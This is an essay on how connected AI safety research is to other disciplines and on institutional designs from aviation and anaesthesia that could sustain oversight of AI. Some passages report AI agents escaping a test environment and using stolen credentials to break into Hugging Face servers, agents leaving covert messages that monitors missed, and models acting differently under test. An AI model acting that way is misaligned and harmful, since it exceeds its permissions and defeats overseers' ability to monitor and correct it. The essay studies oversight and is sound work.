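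### Does the connection depend on a few people?

Roytburg and Miller also claim that the link between the fields is fragile because it depends on a handful of people. They traced the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors and counted how many ran through the best-connected 1% or 5% of authors. They repeated the count in two kinds of randomised network. One kept all the co-authorships but shuffled the safety and ethics labels, and the other kept each person's number of co-authors but changed who those co-authors were.

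| Paths that run through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Co-authors changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 100 well-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 well-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The comparison with shuffled labels shows what would happen if the division between safety and ethics made no difference to who works with whom. The top 1% would still carry 52.9% of the paths. The division adds about five percentage points to that figure, and less than two to the figure for the top 5%. These differences are statistically significant but small. A few prolific people connect the whole research network, whatever they work on.

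Roytburg and Miller's figures don't support their claim that removing these people cuts the connections much faster in the real network than in the randomised ones. Removing 200 authors lowered the share carried by the top 5% by 37 points in the real network, 39 in the network with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with changed co-authors. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the share carried by the top 1% to zero in all three networks, but this was almost inevitable because that group contains only about 46 people.

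Another of their tests gives the claim some support. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so these authors seem to have a disproportionate share of the ties across the divide.

The study covers only conference papers. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they aren't peer reviewed and because many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice. These are sensible reasons, but AI companies publish much of their alignment research as preprints or on their own websites. Lawyers and psychologists often prefer journals, which are also excluded. The study would therefore miss a philosopher at Anthropic who writes only for the company's site, or a law professor who writes for law reviews.

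Safety and ethics are divided by research topic, not by discipline. The study counts a computer scientist who measures racial bias in a face-recognition system under ethics, and a psychologist who tests how well people supervise AI agents under safety. The two groups could therefore merge completely and still consist almost entirely of computer scientists, or stay separate while each took in dozens of psychologists.

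### Who writes alignment research?

None of these studies reports how many alignment researchers trained in psychology, law or any other discipline. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded author affiliations for the papers they reviewed, but published only the papers' topics and methods. The closest substitute is a study of the organisations that authors work for.

In *What holds AI safety together?*, social science doctoral students at Columbia University mapped co-authorship in 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. They chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark works and checking their choices against expert reading lists. More than 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than a tenth had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the authors who most often lay on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had moved between sectors in mid-career,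 such as from a university to a company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a great deal, but mostly without outside co-authors.

This is consistent with the homophily that Roytburg and Miller found. One joint paper is enough to connect two groups of hundreds of people who otherwise never work together, so a network can be both connected and sharply divided. Papers with long author lists, which are common in AI, also connect many people at once.

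The students describe AI safety as a trading zone in which universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while staying independent. Galison used the term more narrowly, for groups with different theories and standards of proof. A professor of machine learning and a company's machine learning researcher probably share both. The people who cross between employers in the data may all have had the same training.

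Readers of the study pointed out that 200 papers is a small sample, and that fellowship programmes for new researchers use mentors from other institutions, which could make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that both points needed checking.

Other evidence suggests that alignment research is growing closer to mainstream computer science. Safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted at three leading machine learning conferences in 2019, and 8.3% at the first two of those conferences held in 2026. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists the most common subjects as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment training, resistance to adversarial inputs, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), all of which fit easily within a computer science department.

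Academics were once wary of AI safety. One interviewee in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion", but says that students are now keen to work in the field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the people concerned with extinction as one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Shared methods make it easier to work together, but they may make it harder for people with different training to join.

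Finding out which disciplines are present would require looking up what each author studied, because an affiliation with OpenAI doesn't show that a researcher is a psychologist. This would be tedious but possible for the 1,815 authors in the Columbia students' sample, since most researchers publish a CV. The order of names on each paper might then hint at who led the work, because in machine learning the first author has usually done most of it and the last has often supervised.

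## Which institutional designs made integration last, and can alignment research copy them?

Publication records can show that an engineer and an anaesthetist wrote a paper together, but not why the engineer kept working at the hospital after the grant ended. In aviation and medicine, six kinds of arrangement kept outsiders or their methods in place for years, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

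| Arrangement | Historical case | How long it lasted | Nearest AI counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing posts inside the host organisation | The psychology branch at Wright Field | 1945 until at least 1994 | Philosophers at Anthropic, outside assessors at OpenAI |
| A neutral body that holds sensitive reports | NASA's aviation reporting system | Since 1976 | Incident databases, whistleblower protection |
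| A foundation shared by rival interests | The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation | Since 1985 | UK AISI's Alignment Project, advisory councils |
| Long contracts that train doctoral students | The US Navy's contract with the University of Illinois | 20 years | Fellowships for people from other fields |
| A regulatory duty to use the expertise | The FDA's human factors requirement for medical devices | Since 2011 | State laws, voluntary safety cases |
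| A shared simulator | Stanford's re-created operating theatre | Since the late 1980s | Joint tests of OpenAI's monitoring system |

A list of arrangements that lasted makes their designs look more reliable than they are. Better evidence comes from cases where two arrangements had the same sponsor but only one survived.

### Posts inside the organisation

The psychology branch at Wright Field worked among engineers, so its psychologists heard about a new cockpit while the drawings could still be changed, whereas a consultant arrives after somebody has noticed a problem. The branch survived the cuts of 1958, which closed the air force's Personnel and Training Research Center, though the center employed far more psychologists. The engineers sent the branch problems and spare money, while the center had its own laboratories at nine bases. This suggests that posts last longer when they are close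 to the people who need them, although the air force may have lost interest in the center's subjects.

A post can also last for decades and achieve little. The branch could not get the three-pointer altimeter replaced, and many patient safety specialists in England have the title but no protected time to do the work. The best evidence that a post makes people safer is that preventable harm from drugs fell sharply after pharmacists joined doctors on their rounds.

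Anthropic's philosophers hold posts of this kind, while OpenAI is trying a looser arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, announces agreements with four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. Protocols cover their conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

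Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's pilot fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four groups credible and credits OpenAI for acting without being forced to, but concludes that the pilot does not meet the pledge.

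Even with full access, these assessors would mainly add independence. All four groups specialise in testing AI models or working out what happens inside them, so they know much the same things as the researchers they assess. Embedding more of them at OpenAI would not add expertise in human error, such as why a tired reviewer approves a bad change.

### Somebody neutral to tell

The early history of NASA's reporting system is the closest thing to an experiment on any of the six designs. Hardly anyone reported to the FAA's programme in 1975, but reporting rose about tenfold after NASA took over the next year. The FAA funded both versions, both offered a waiver, and both followed the same crash, so neither funding nor timing explains the difference. Pilots' organisations opposed the first version and supported the second, but largely because NASA would receive the reports.

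This is good evidence that people file more reports when the recipient is neutral, but not that the reports prevent crashes. The design has two weaknesses. NASA can't make anyone fix a hazard, and the program is funded by the regulator, which the reports may embarrass.

O'Connor's *The Right Stuff for AI* notes that groups were already building AI incident databases modeled on aviation's in 2023. A database that relies on press reports will contain only what the public already knows. It would have missed the United Airlines crew who nearly hit Mount Weather and told only their employer. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposes a button in every AI product that sends unsafe answers to both the company and a joint safety body. That would collect far more, but users see only the answers, while the people who know that a test went badly, or that nobody was monitoring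 it, work for the company.

Some of those people asked for protection in 2024. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for 'right to warn'* reprints an open letter from current and former employees of leading AI companies. Among other things, the employees wanted to be able to raise concerns anonymously with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, which would be the counterpart of NASA.

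California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and forbids them to punish certain safety staff for disclosing a catastrophic danger. It protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but not to private evaluators.

### Rivals on one board, or one donor

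The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation gave doctors, nurses, manufacturers, insurers and lawyers somewhere to discuss accidents while they disagreed about money. Its grants came to only about $1.5 million in 13 years, so a large budget can't explain its influence. Its timing may, because it opened while malpractice premiums were soaring, soon after a television programme had frightened patients, and just before new monitors came into wide use. Nobody has found a similar specialty that had these conditions but no foundation, so it is hard to tell how much the foundation itself contributed. The particular danger of this design is that members can use it to promote their own products, as the monitor makers on the board could have done.

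Higgins proposes something similar for AI, modelled on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Airlines, unions and government agencies formed this group in 1997 and agreed not to compete on safety. They share data from flight recorders and staff reports and look for dangerous trends, such as runway approaches becoming too fast, before they cause a crash.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project comes closest among existing bodies. It has £30 million from the government and other backers, and it accepts applications from cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists, so it can support disciplines that no AI company wants to hire from. But a research fund doesn't give rivals a reason to discuss their failures with one another, as the foundation's board does.

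The Alignment Project fund also has to continue without some leaders of the team that ran it. Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau joined researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment, to found a non-profit now called Resolution. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported its launch in June under its original name, Sequent.

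Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. If money is what makes integration last, Resolution should do very well, since the full $160 million is about a hundred times what the anaesthesia foundation spent on grants in its first 13 years, without adjusting for inflation.

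Resolution chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because its researchers may find only obstacles to alignment, in which case "we might need to yell". That makes it independent of the companies, but all of its initial funding comes from one philanthropic donor. It hopes to end that dependence once it has results to show.

Resolution plans to create a trading zone. Research directors will have substantial autonomy over their areas, including hiring and team culture, but many researchers will work in one building and talk regularly. The founders expect the areas to fill one another's gaps. For example, learning theorists might find when during training a model's behaviour is easiest to change, and supervision researchers could decide what to change it to.

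However, the areas listed so far draw on computer science, mathematics and game theory. Psychology isn't among them, even though Irving argued in 2019 that debate depends on how well people judge. The list may change depending on which research directors join.

An advisory council differs from a shared foundation because the company picks the members and decides what to do with their advice. OpenAI, for example, formed an eight-member council on well-being in 2025. The safety and security committee it created in 2024 was even less independent because it included many of the company's own directors. Advisory councils cost little and may catch obvious mistakes, but they can at most give advice.

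### Contracts long enough for a doctorate

The outsiders in a field eventually retire, and somebody has to train their successors. The Navy's 20-year contract with the laboratory at Illinois let students finish doctorates and take jobs in industry, so the field survived when the laboratory closed for a time in 1965. But the laboratory grew during a boom in military aviation, when manufacturers might have found psychologists anyway. No comparable field went without such contracts, so we can't tell how much of the field's survival was due to the contract and how much to the boom.

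AI's closest counterparts are much shorter. The PIBBSS fellowship, which began in 2022, pairs researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences with alignment mentors for about three months. Fellows can find out in that time whether the work interests them, but they probably can't gain interactional expertise, which took Harry Collins several years among physicists. Those who want to continue still have to find a job.

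Resolution does not plan to fill this gap. It intends to hire experienced researchers and currently has no plan to recruit people who would need substantial mentoring. The founders acknowledge that they may reduce opportunities for younger researchers by competing for the same few senior people, and that healthy sciences usually have strong ties between generations. They ask for ideas, such as positions similar to university postdocs.

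Resolution's policy makes sense if it is right that superintelligence may arrive within a few years. The Illinois laboratory opened six years before an aircraft company hired its first graduate, and that may be too long to wait. But if superintelligence takes longer than Resolution expects, alignment research will have spent its best-funded years competing for senior researchers and training few new ones. People from other disciplines need that training most.

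### A duty to use the expertise

When budgets are tight, managers cut specialists whose work nobody requires. After the FDA required human factors work on medical devices, device makers hired many more specialists, while American hospitals, which had no such requirement, mostly did without them. Because both industries were part of American health care and had money, this comparison is the second-best evidence for any of the six designs, though hospitals and device makers differ in other ways.

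Duties fail when a company can meet them formally without achieving their purpose. For example, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX even though Boeing had wrongly predicted how pilots would react to a fault.

Existing AI laws and companies' voluntary safety cases address what a developer must do about danger, but let the company decide who should do it. If a law required AI companies to employ psychologists, they might hire a few and ignore them, so a better rule would require a result that only the right expertise can achieve. O'Connor points to the US military's standard for flying qualities, which covers how an aircraft performs with a pilot at the controls as well as on its own. An AI equivalent could require a company to plant faults in an agent's work and show what share its reviewers catch. The company would soon need someone who can run that test and explain a poor result.

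O'Connor suggests that a consortium of companies and public bodies could maintain such standards. The standards would also need to differ by use, because a medical AI system deserves more scrutiny than one that picks recipes.

### A simulator to argue over

People from different disciplines work together more easily when they can look at the same thing. In Gaba's re-created operating theatre, an engineer, a psychologist and an anaesthetist could watch the same staged emergency and disagree about it. The evidence that the simulator improves safety is weak, but the evidence that it brings disciplines together looks stronger. However, grants from the foundation paid for some of that collaboration, so the foundation may deserve some of the credit.

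OpenAI allowed something comparable in 2026. For three weeks from 21 July, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), METR found vulnerabilities in the earlier version it examined. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting the version in use, but METR had not checked this claim.

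Like the simulator, the monitoring system gave people from several organisations something to attack and discuss together. The testers looked for weaknesses in the software, but a human factors specialist could have studied the people who receive its warnings, for example by sending them a real alert after two hundred false ones and timing their response.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dispute that followed shows what a protected channel for safety information would have to cover.

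Its background was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine internal records of the incident. Korbak was the technical contact for their investigation, and Balesni also worked on the case.

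The three say OpenAI's reasons were pretexts. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives their accounts. Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that he got no details and nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

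OpenAI says an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including continuing to work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

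Later in October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to EconoTimes's summary of the report, the staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI considered the app unapproved but said using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

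OpenAI has not publicly described what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to do a safety job well. OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024, said the stated reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers, though *OpenAI #8*, a commentary from that year, warns that this is only his account.

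If an independent body like NASA's had existed for AI, in Korbak's case it would have needed a written agreement with OpenAI on what OpenAI's employees could discuss, and a promise that the company would not use those conversations as evidence against them. Pilots have a similar protection, called use immunity.

According to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Pilots who report to NASA don't have to do this, because its analysts receive the full story and remove anything that could identify someone. If employees of an AI company must edit their own reports, they risk losing their jobs if they misjudge what is sensitive. A neutral body could receive everything and do the editing itself, but AI companies would have to trust it with their most valuable secrets, whereas an airline has much less to lose when NASA learns that a crew misread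 a chart.

Wang's case concerned access to an inbox, so protecting conversations would not have helped her, but a waiver like the FAA's might have. If she had been able to report the leftover access promptly to somebody outside the IT department, OpenAI could have removed it without punishing her. However, the FAA's waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, and OpenAI might argue that reading an executive's email was deliberate.

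An approved channel would also have made the Signal chats less necessary. The messages in those chats might have settled part of the dispute, but they were set to disappear and are now gone. NASA doesn't keep names or original reports, but an AI body might have to store an encrypted copy of each conversation in case an employer later claims that an employee leaked something.

The threat to pilots comes from the FAA, which agreed to limit its own powers, but the threat to these researchers came from a private employer, which neither an evaluator nor an incident database can overrule. A law or contract would have to bind the employer in advance and name an arbitrator who could see the evidence. OpenAI's November protocols include rules on disputes and on assessors' conversations with employees, but these rules won't be properly tested until an assessor learns something the company would prefer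 to keep private.

### Does the comparison with aviation and anaesthesia hold?

All six designs come from fields whose accidents were hard to miss. Higgins counts more than 89,000 aeroplane accidents since 1903, and about 185,000 people have died in civilian ones. Alignment researchers had few undisputed accidents until recently, though the Hugging Face break-in now gives them one. But failures of this kind can stay hidden for much longer than an airliner crash could. In a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asks why OpenAI missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents left on public websites over several weeks.

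A reporting system loses little when accidents are rare, since NASA and Jeffrey Cooper both learned mostly from mistakes that people had survived. Hidden failures are a bigger problem because nobody can report what they haven't noticed. Airlines now supplement staff reports by analysing the flight recorders from every flight. The equivalent for AI would be complete records of what agents do that an outside body could inspect. Representative Casar's office has asked OpenAI whether it was monitoring the agent during the break-in, and whether models under evaluation run on a separate system without monitoring by default.

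Aircraft also change slowly. A pilot from 1945 would recognize the wheel-shaped knob that pilots feel for today, but an AI company may replace its best model within months. O'Connor explains that flight testers start with the conditions they understand best and expand step by step to the limits of the design. An AI system's limits may keep moving, and the same input can produce different outputs.

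Detailed regulations and simulators built around one model therefore become outdated quickly. Permanent posts last better because an on-site specialist can keep up with each change. Long training also stays useful if it is about people. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observations about operators in industrial plants still explain much of what goes wrong when programmers supervise an AI agent, because human attention has not changed.

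A more serious difference is that an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a wing bends the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it. Some aviation tests have been misleading, such as Boeing's simulations that left out the other alarms pilots would hear, but engineers could fix them by making them more realistic. If a model can recognise tests, a test has to be so realistic that the model can't distinguish it from actual use.

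This problem most weakens the shared simulator and any regulatory duty that a company can meet by passing a test. Resolution exists largely because of it, and its founders want principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in controlled conditions will continue in long, real-world tasks. Embedded assessors and incident reports are less affected, provided they cover real use, so it matters how much assessors may see. Senator Blumenthal's office asked OpenAI why it had given METR and Redwood data from only a limited period. Experimental psychologists may also be useful, because they have long had to study people who know they are in an experiment.

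Pilots die in the same crashes as their passengers, and anaesthetists pay higher insurance premiums when their colleagues injure people. Few AI engineers suffer so directly when a system fails. O'Connor adds that software companies tolerate more risk because they can fix a program quickly and their failures have rarely killed anyone.

Many AI staff nevertheless care about the danger. According to NPR, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. A reporting channel could work with staff like these. A shared foundation would be harder to sustain. Rising insurance costs helped bring the anaesthetists and manufacturers together, and AI companies have not yet faced costs that large for the harm their models do.

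Aviation and medical device makers also had regulators that could ground an aircraft or keep a pump off the market. In the United States, members of Congress have sent OpenAI questions, and California requires some reporting, but the embedded assessors are there because the company invited them. Unlike regulatory duties, posts, fellowships and research funds can survive without a regulator, although a company or donor may withdraw them at any time.

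Finally, AI has only a handful of leading companies, and they compete hard, but competition does not always damage safety. Longterm Wiki's *Aviation industry shows* summarises a 2020 study in which Will Hunt interviewed experts about the use of AI in aviation. He found little sign that companies were cutting corners on safety to get ahead, and some signs of a gradual "race to the top", in which rivals push one another to be safer. That may be because regulators stopped companies from lowering safety standards. Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators was also a small example of a race to the top, although OpenAI has so far delivered less than he promised.

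Having few companies makes a shared foundation easier to set up, because all the key people can meet together, but it makes anonymous reporting much harder. NASA receives thousands of reports a month, so one about a misread chart could come from almost any crew. If an alert describes a flaw in how a leading AI company monitors its agents, readers could guess the company, and the company could probably guess which of a few employees had reported it. A neutral body could wait to publish until it had similar reports from several companies, but not if the flaw were urgent.
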